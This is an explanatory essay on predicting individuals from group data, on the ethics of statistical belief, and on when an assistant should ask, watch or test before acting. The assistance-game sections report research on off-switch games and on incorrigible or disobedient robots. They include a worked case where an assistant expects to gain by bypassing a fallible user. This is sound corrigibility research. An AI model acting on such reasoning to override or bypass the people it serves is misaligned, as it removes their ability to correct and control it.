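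The organisers also built a simple model with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age nine. The best entries did only somewhat better than this model, and many did worse. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the truth. For eviction, job loss and job training, the errors were largest for the families that experienced them, the people an agency would most want to identify.

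The six outcomes were not unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes from the same study (*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*). The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. Across all outcomes, the chosen model's median gain in R² over a single-variable model was 0.01. The more predictable outcomes were mostly physical traits or circumstances that change slowly, such as the child's height (0.62) and the household's income (0.53). These results come from half of the families, because the researchers are keeping the other half for a final check.

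### Why the predictions failed

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide the error into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error comes from differences between people whose recorded facts are identical. Learning error is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average for those people. Recording more facts narrows the group, which reduces the first kind of error, but leaves fewer comparable people to learn from, which can increase the second. This is the trade-off in Reichenbach's advice. Even if all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no questions, they would allow far more combinations of answers than there have ever been people.

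The researchers interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the records had missed. They chose many whose children had much higher or lower grades than the best model predicted. The model had predicted an average of 3.15 out of 4 for a boy they call Charles, who reported 1.75. He attended an online school and had worked that term in the basement, where he often played video games. A girl with a predicted average of 2.71 reported 1.25. At age nine she had said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, but in the interview she described physical fights and being put out of the house. Another girl did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning, which no survey question had covered.

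These accounts show how much people with identical records can differ. They are weaker evidence about causes, since the families were explaining results they already knew, and other children may have played video games all term without failing. Lundberg and colleagues also stress that a group's average can be well known even when its members vary widely. For example, a school district could correctly forecast how many pupils will need tutors next year without knowing which ones.

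Some researchers now hope language models can reduce the learning error. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) rewrite each event in a person's life as a short text record and train a model with 24 billion parameters on 18 kinds of task. The model's general knowledge of how lives go is meant to make up for the small number of people in such studies. It might do so, but it cannot supply events that happened after the records ended. Cantrell and colleagues did not test newer methods of this kind and consider it an open question how well they would perform on the same outcomes.

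Prediction was more successful in *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* (2025), which used essays by people born in Britain in 1958. An essay is evidence about the individual, because its vocabulary and reasoning are the writer's own. They also bear directly on cognitive ability, so this result gives little reason to expect similar success in predicting evictions or job losses. According to the study, the school careers of people born in 1958 may also not be comparable with those of today's pupils.

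### Do language models make groups look too uniform?

Simulated participants in the gambling study varied less than real ones, and language models may also understate the variety within social groups. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested this on four models from 2023. They asked each model to speak as a member of one of 16 groups, defined by race, gender, age or disability, and compared the answers with those of 3,200 human participants. The models' answers varied less on nearly every measure. In 100 answers to the same question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five possible positions. When speaking as non-binary people, models often described the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored. The human participants' accounts were more complicated, and one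 participant used both "he" and "they".

Later training in helpfulness is a more likely cause than the training objective, which Wang and colleagues blame for rewarding the likeliest text at the expense of variety. They also suggest helpfulness training as a cause for the two GPT models. The objective is an incomplete explanation because, if 70% of a group gives one answer, a model minimises its expected error by giving that answer a probability of 0.7. A probability of 0.99 would more than double the error.

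Their second explanation is that text that names a group often comes from outsiders. When asked to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. On questions like this one, the models' answers for people with impaired vision and for non-binary people were often closer to outsiders' imitations of those groups than to what members wrote.

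Newer models still have this problem. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave some of them the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three American surveys. Across seven combinations of model and survey, the spread of answers within each party was between 41% and 91% of the real spread. GPT-6.1-Sol had the lowest figure, but it was tested on only one survey and answered all the questions at once, unlike the other models.

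*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports that the four models it tested exaggerated the differences between groups. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. This is compatible with models understating the differences within groups, because the share of variation that a group explains is the variance between groups divided by the total variance. If the variance is 1 between groups and 9 within them, the share is 10%. Halving the standard deviation within the groups cuts the variance within them to 2.25 and raises the share to 31%, even though the groups are no further apart. Models seem to make the members of a group more alike and also make the groups more distinct.

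Chen and colleagues also tested whether the models could predict individuals' answers, comparing them with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among people with the same demographic profile, or among a broader group where necessary. No model beat the table. On American attitudes, the best model tied with it at 59%. On questions about values in 63 countries, the table was right 39% of the time, while the models were right 17% to 25% of the time when they had to give a single answer.

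Underestimating the variety within a group has the same effect on an assistant's predictions as giving the group prior too much weight. The spread of Beta(7, 3) is 43% of the spread of Beta(0.7, 0.3), so an assistant that understated the differences between engineers by that much would give the new engineer a 50% chance of accepting instead of the correct 14%. This is only an illustration. The surveys show how models answer on behalf of strangers, and none of these researchers tested whether assistants give too little weight to the record of someone they know.

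Developers can increase variety by making a model's output more random, but this makes each simulated person inconsistent. When Bang and colleagues tried this and similar remedies with the model Qwen, a simulated person's answers on two occasions agreed only 33% to 59% as well as a real person's. Their own method gives each simulated person lasting traits, such as interest in politics and disagreements with their party. At a similar level of consistency, it reproduced the connections between people's opinions better than six other methods in all six comparisons. But it assigns the traits at random, so it makes the simulated group more realistic without adding information about any particular voter.

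To distinguish a voter from their group, a model needs evidence from that voter. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) reports that, on all four scales it examined, simulated people based on a respondent's other survey answers varied more than those based on demographics alone. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), even a model trained on real answers from an earlier round of a survey underestimated how much people would disagree, though it identified which questions would divide them most.

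### Can an accurate statistic wrong someone?

In 1995, the historian John Hope Franklin gave a dinner at his club in Washington the evening before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the Black men in the building may well have been staff. Philosophers use the case to ask whether there was anything wrong with her belief that Franklin was staff too, as well as with how she behaved.

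One view is that a belief that fits the evidence cannot be at fault, because beliefs are supposed to be true and a conclusion does not become less probable because it is hurtful. A doctor who ignored the fact that a disease is more common in one population would miss cases there. Georgi Gardiner (2018) argues that ordinary standards of evidence can explain what goes wrong in troubling cases, without any special moral rule. Franklin, for instance, pointed out that all the attendants wore uniforms, so the woman had overlooked good evidence about him in particular.

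Rima Basu replies with cases that contain no such mistake. A waiter knows from accurate figures that Black diners tip less on average, infers that a Black customer will leave a small tip, and turns out to be right. Basu holds that the belief itself wrongs the customer. A defender of the first view can answer that the figures show only that the customer will probably tip less than average, and that the waiter wrongs him only by concluding more than this or by serving him worse.

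Jessie Munton (2019) finds a different fault in some accurate generalisations. People who learn a statistic usually also form a belief about where it applies, and that belief can be wrong even if the statistic is correct. For example, someone might treat a racial difference in tipping that depends on income as a fixed fact about race, and expect it among diners for whom it doesn't hold. This explains how a true statistic can mislead, but it leaves open whether someone who applies the statistic only where it holds does anything wrong.

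Tamar Gendler (2011) thinks that people in an unequal society face a problem whether they ignore or absorb facts about how race and occupation are correlated. If they ignore these facts, they neglect relevant information. If they absorb them, the associations come to mind automatically and distort their judgement of individuals, and suppressing them takes effort. Katherine Puddifoot (2017) objects that this overstates the conflict between ethics and accuracy. If an association leads someone to overlook that a person isn't wearing a staff uniform, resisting it makes her judgement both fairer and more accurate.

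Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986) gives a legal example in which a weaving taxi causes an accident at night, and six of the ten taxis in town belong to the Red Cab company. It is 60% likely that a Red Cab was responsible, but most people think a court should not make the company pay on that basis. Thomson argues that this is because the court lacks individualised evidence, meaning evidence with a suitable causal connection to the fact in question. A witness who says the taxi was red would normally say so because it was red, whereas the company's share of the taxis would be the same whoever caused the accident. The same distinction applies to the engineer. Whatever made her decline four early meetings may make her decline the fifth, but it did not contribute to the 70% figure.

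Frederick Schauer (2003) argues that the contrast between statistics and a witness's testimony is less sharp than it seems, because a court trusts a witness based on generalisations about how well people see and remember. A poor witness may also be right less often than a guess based on statistics. Thomson's defenders can accept both points, since she was asking what justifies holding someone liable, and a court may need more for that than the best available guess.

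According to a view called moral encroachment, the evidence a belief requires depends partly on the harm it would do if it were false. For example, someone who visited a bank on a Saturday last month may reasonably believe it is open on Saturdays if nothing depends on being right, but not if a missed payment would mean someone loses their house. Mistaking a guest for a servant because of his race adds to a long history of similar insults, so on this view a percentage alone can't justify believing that he is a servant. Critics answer that the stakes affect only what a person should do. One can keep the probability at 0.7 and choose an action based on how harmful a mistake would be, as in the rule for interruptions.

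Renée Jorgensen Bolinger (2020) takes up part of this criticism. She accepts that people may believe the probability that the figures support, but argues that they should not treat a conclusion about someone as settled when the risk of error falls unfairly on that person. An assistant could follow her advice by recording "engineers accept 70% of early meetings" but not "she accepts early meetings".

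Moral encroachment does not easily account for cases with very strong statistics. If 99.9% of the people in the club were staff, the evidence might meet even a demanding standard, but Franklin would still have a complaint. Basu draws on P. F. Strawson's distinction between engaging with someone as a person and regarding them as an object to manage or predict. She argues that people owe one another the first, even in their private thoughts. Her view explains why being predicted can offend someone even when the prediction is right.

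Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen (2011) doubts that anyone can meet this demand in full, because judgements about individuals rest on generalisations too. A prediction that the engineer will decline a fifth early meeting relies on how people who have declined four usually behave. Benjamin Eidelson (2015) offers a more modest standard. He argues that one can use statistics and still treat people as individuals, as long as one gives reasonable weight to what they have made of their own lives and respects their capacity to choose differently. An assistant that still assumes the engineer likes early meetings after she has declined four fails this standard, however sound its figures are. The standard leaves open how much weight is reasonable, and a beta distribution cannot determine this, because the weight that makes predictions most accurate may be less than a person is owed.

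## When should an agent ask or test instead of inferring?

The scheduling assistant could weigh the new engineer's four refusals against the average for engineers, or it could ask her whether she can attend early meetings. But asking takes up her time, and her answer may not change what the assistant does.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose a travel assistant believes that its user wants her usual Thursday train ticket, which she cannot return. Buying the ticket gains 10 if the belief is right and loses 20 if it is wrong. Asking first costs 1, and if she says no, the assistant buys nothing, which is worth 0. If p is the probability that the belief is right, the two options are worth:

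Buying at once: 10p − 20(1 − p)

Asking first: 10p − 1

| Confidence | Buying at once | Asking first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | 4 | Ask |
| 70% | 1 | 6 | Ask |
| 95% | 8.5 | 8.5 | Either |
| 97% | 9.1 | 8.7 | Buy |

The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do with the answer than without it, before subtracting the cost of asking. At 70% confidence it is 7 − 1 = 6, well above the question's cost of 1. At 97% it is only 9.7 − 9.1 = 0.6. When the assistant would otherwise buy, the answer helps only by preventing a wasted ticket, so its value is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the loss, 20(1 − p). This equals the cost of the question at 95% confidence.

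The break-even point, like the threshold for interruptions, depends on the stakes. It would fall to 50% if the user could return the ticket for a fee of 2, and rise to 99.5% if a wrong ticket cost her 200. An assistant that always asks below 90% confidence would therefore ask too often in the first case and too rarely in the second.

The calculation also requires the assistant's confidence to be well calibrated. Suppose the assistant is overconfident, and beliefs it holds with 97% confidence are true only 80% of the time. It buys at once and gets 4 on average, when asking first would get it 7. Underconfidence does less harm in this example. An assistant that reports 80% confidence when it is right 97% of the time asks a needless question and gets 8.7 on average, instead of the 9.1 it would get by buying at once.

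In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models do this calculation. The model lists what the user might want, assigns each possibility a probability, and proposes a few questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers. It then predicts how a user with each aim would reply and how each reply would change the best action. If no question would improve the outcome enough to justify asking it, the model acts.

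In tasks ranging from guessing an animal to recommending flights, this method matched or beat the best alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned those alternatives by hand. However, the researchers chose the penalty for each question themselves, so the result does not show that real users would tolerate the number of questions it asked.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the user's ability to correct an assistant after it acts. With a return fee of 2 and 70% confidence, buying the ticket is worth 6.4 and asking is worth 6, so the assistant should buy it and let the user object. The method also distinguishes useful questions from merely informative ones. Learning whether the user travels for work might reveal a lot about her, but it is worth nothing here if she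 needs the same ticket either way.

In tests on household tasks with users simulated by a language model, the method satisfied 56% to 59% of the users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions in these tasks, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6% better than a baseline that always asked. Some of the improvement may come from another part of the method, which compares several possible actions before choosing one.

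### Assistance games

In these calculations, the designer tells the agent to weigh questions against actions. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a setting in which an agent has a reason to seek guidance without such an instruction. Researchers now call it an assistance game. A person and a robot both receive the same reward:

R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

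Here, s is the state of the world, aᴴ is the person's action, aᴿ is the robot's action and θ describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ, so the robot starts with a prior over θ and revises it as the person acts. The robot aims to maximise the person's reward, so if it sees someone make coffee every morning, it learns to make coffee for her, not to want coffee for itself.

The person also has a reason to teach the robot. In an example from the paper, she makes two office supplies (paperclips, staples or one of each), and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.51. If she considers only her own two items, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.02. A robot that thought all values of θ equally likely would conclude that she much prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes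 one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them. In an assistance game, people may accept a slightly worse result to make their wishes clear to the robot. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the right conclusion for the robot to draw from an action therefore depends on what the person would have done in other circumstances.

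*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies the idea to a robot that can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person stop it. If the travel assistant is 70% confident about the ticket, letting the user decide is worth 7, because she would stop a wrong purchase, while buying without her approval is worth 1. If the assistant were certain, letting her decide would add nothing.

The case for deferring to her weakens if she makes mistakes. Suppose she wrongly approves or blocks a purchase 10% of the time. At 70% confidence, deferring to her is still worth 5.7. At 97%, deferring is worth about 8.7 and buying without her approval is worth 9.1, so the assistant expects to do better by bypassing her. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that with a person of limited rationality, a robot will leave its off-switch working only if it is uncertain about what she wants.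 But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot that is too uncertain defers so often that it is of little use.

### When the robot has the wrong model of the person

An agent that considers only the possibilities its designers gave it can rule out all but one and still be wrong. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructs cases in which a programmer's error in the reward function removes a robot's incentive to follow a shutdown command.

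*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows how an agent comes to disobey people when its model of their preferences leaves out something they care about. Suppose the travel assistant assumes that people care only about low fares and short journeys. A user who needs step-free access tells it to book a train that is slower and more expensive than another. No weighting of price and speed makes this the best choice, so the assistant concludes that she has made a mistake and books the other train, however often she repeats the instruction.

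Always obeying would avoid this error but cause others. For example, a self-driving car that always obeyed would let a child switch it to manual control by accident. Milli and colleagues prove that if people are not perfectly rational, a robot with a correct model of them does better by acting on its estimate of their preferences than by following every order.

One proposal is that designers have a robot consider more things a person might care about than seem necessary. In the simulations behind this proposal, including irrelevant considerations made the robot more obedient at first but did not stop it from eventually doing as well as possible. Leaving out relevant ones made it less obedient than it should have been, and it sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed.

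They also suggest a trial period in which the robot follows every order and checks whether its model can explain each one. If the model often can't, the robot continues to obey. A trial of ten orders improved the results when the robot's model lacked some considerations, and did no harm otherwise. But the simulated people chose according to the noisy-choice formula, and the theorem on inferring wants implies that no check based on behaviour alone can detect every wrong model of how people choose.

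Another remedy is to learn the model of the person from data. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, did this for an assistant that helps players build houses in the video game *Minecraft* without being told the design. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. After five minutes, a model of the player that maximised reward had built 96% of a house, while real players had built 42%. A model that combined planning with imitation of five recorded players reached 44%, and the researchers used it to train the assistant.

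Real players rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for the human helper. The first assistant also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks. This is good evidence that assistance games can work at scale, although a house with a fixed plan is a much clearer goal than most people have.

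### Do language models ask when a request is unclear?

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the usual way of training language models discourages clarifying questions, because it rewards single replies that people rate highly. A question is only a step towards a good answer, so it may get a lower rating than a confident guess.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. One example is "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But when asked to answer the questions, even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Giving the models relevant documents made them ask even less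 often.

The gap between recognising ambiguity and acting on it is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Most of the models labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, so some of their success at recognising ambiguity came from overusing the label. The researchers told the models to answer directly and did not separately count replies that gave an answer for each film, though such replies may be more helpful than a clarifying question. All ten models are old by the standards of late 2026.

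More reasoning may not help. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased.

An agent is sometimes right not to ask. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) finds that people working together on a task rarely ask about ambiguous wording directly. They often leave details out to be brief, and spelling them out would not help with the task. Language models sometimes ask about such wording, for instance which object "the previous one" refers to. A good benchmark should therefore penalise needless questions as well as missing ones. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) does this by scoring whether a model correctly chooses to ask or answer at each turn of a conversation.

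### Learning preferences through questions

An assistant can also ask about someone's preferences before it needs them. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 interviewed some of the 388 participants for five minutes about which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead. The model then predicted each person's answers to new cases.

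Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the written paragraphs on all three topics, although the difference was not statistically significant for the bread question. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less so. Both groups gave similar answers to the new cases, so the interviews did not noticeably change people's preferences. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the study is better evidence about the method than about how well current assistants would do.

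People's descriptions of their preferences can be wrong. One study participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". The participant had probably not thought of universities when writing the rule. An assistant can reduce such errors by asking about specific cases as well as general rules.

Sometimes neither a person's answer nor their behaviour is clearly the better guide. Someone may say she wants to read more foreign news but mostly open celebrity stories. Her answer may describe a habit she would like to have, and an assistant that relied only on her clicks would make that habit harder to form.

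Asking is also less useful when the user's answers are unreliable. If her answer about the ticket is wrong 10% of the time, asking is better only when the agent is less than about 89% confident, compared with 95% when her answers are always right.

Users also tire of questions. If the assistant has already interrupted its user several times and the penalty for another question is 5 instead of 1, the break-even point falls to 75%. The timing of a question matters too. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites experiments by Adamczyk and Bailey in which how well people did their tasks depended on when they were interrupted.

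A question is more useful when its answer settles several decisions. At 97% confidence, asking about one ticket is not worthwhile, because the expected saving is only 0.6. If the same answer settles two tickets that the assistant is about to buy, the expected saving is 1.2 and the question is worth asking. Letting users edit stored statements also helps, because they can correct a mistake when it suits them.

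### When is watching someone worth the time?

Watching takes time too, and the person may never do anything informative. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) studied how people choose between watching others and testing for themselves in an online game. Players looked for treasure that was often behind a coloured barrier, which they could pass only with an amulet held by one of several wizards. They could walk to the wizards and try them, losing 3 points per step and 5 points per wizard, or watch another character move, losing 1 point per step watched. Some of the other characters knew which wizard had the amulet, but players did not know which treasure each character wanted.

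The researchers' model compares the expected cost of exploring at once with the expected cost of watching first:

Cost of watching = Σ pᵢ × (c × Tᵢ + Cᵢ)

Each i is a hypothesis about what the other character wants and believes, and pᵢ is its probability. Tᵢ is the number of steps the player would have to watch if that hypothesis were true. The cost of watching one step is c, and Cᵢ is the cost of the exploration that would remain.

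Suppose the player would lose 30 points by exploring immediately. If the character needs the same amulet as the player, watching for six steps would lose 6 points but reveal the right wizard, and exploring would then lose only 20 more, for a total of 26. If the character wants a treasure with no barrier, four steps of watching would not help, and the player would lose 34 points in all. If there is a 75% chance that the character needs the amulet, watching first has an expected loss of 28 points, so it is worthwhile. At 40%, the expected loss rises to 30.8 points, so the player should explore immediately.

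The researchers recruited 321 people for four versions of the game and analysed the results of 298. They set the model's parameters in advance. Its predictions of how long people would watch correlated with how long they did at 0.90 or more in every version. On a stricter measure that also penalises differences between the predicted and actual times, it scored 0.89 overall. Simpler models, which left out either the other character's aims or the cost of watching, scored at most 0.21.

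People watched a novice instead of the expert when the novice was about to try a wizard and the result would settle the question. They also watched more than the model predicted, perhaps because they were curious or unsure of their own judgement.

The study concerns human observers, but an artificial agent could use the same calculation. It would also have to account for the loss of privacy, which the game left out because the other characters were computer programs. An assistant that watches a colleague's screen to learn how she files expenses may save its user time, but the colleague loses some privacy.

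### What a small experiment can reveal

An agent can't settle some questions by watching, however long it watches. In the expenses example, people who received reminders were late more often, because the manager mostly reminded overloaded employees. Suppose the assistant instead tosses a coin for each of the 200 employees to decide who gets a reminder. Then neither workload nor anything else about the employees, recorded or not, influences who gets one. The assistant can expect about 30% of the reminded employees and 40% of the others to be late, and that difference is the true effect of the reminders.

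The experiment removes the confounder, but with only 100 people in each group, random variation could easily make the measured difference 13 percentage points too high or too low. The assistant would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

Offering an option at random can also correct a belief about one person. Suppose the assistant that showed its user only vegetarian restaurants adds steakhouses to her list on randomly chosen evenings. If vegetarians choose a vegetarian restaurant from such a list 95% of the time and other people do so 30% of the time, seeing her choose a steakhouse once divides the odds that she is vegetarian by 14. The timing has to be random because if the assistant added steakhouses only when she was meeting clients, her choice might reflect their tastes rather than hers.

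*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) shows mathematically that an agent can learn a shared reward function efficiently if its own actions have a large enough effect on the situations that arise. Adding an extra line to a list of restaurants creates a situation the agent can learn from, with little inconvenience to the user. Buying the wrong train ticket to see whether the user complains would carry a penalty of 20, compared with 1 for asking a question. In other cases, such as hiring, an agent may not expect its gains from exploring to make up for the losses, even when exploring would benefit the people it overlooks.

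### When does a test need consent?

The participants in Ying and colleagues' game gave informed consent, and a Harvard committee approved the study. People who use an assistant at work or at home usually have no such committee to protect them, and may not know that it is testing them.

If an assistant only changes the order of two equally suitable restaurants, its user won't mind, and a general explanation that it sometimes varies its suggestions should be enough. The case for specific consent is much stronger when a test could leave someone worse off than the normal service would. If the company already reminds overloaded employees, using a coin toss to decide who gets a reminder would take reminders away from some of them, and they might be reimbursed late.

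A test can also do harm through what it reveals. An assistant might suspect that its user has stopped drinking and suggest a wine bar to find out. The suggestion could tempt her if she is trying to stay sober, and her response would reveal information about her health that she had not chosen to share. The assistant should not run this test without her agreement, even if it estimates that the value of the information outweighs the expected harm, because that estimate comes from the same model of her that the test is meant to check.

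Asking permission immediately before each test can spoil the result, because people may behave differently when they know which option is the test. A user can instead agree in advance to occasional tests of a certain kind, such as unfamiliar restaurants but nothing to do with health or money, and withdraw at any time. This works less well in a workplace, where employees may feel unable to refuse. An employer could let a staff representative approve the tests, and could keep managers from learning who opted out.
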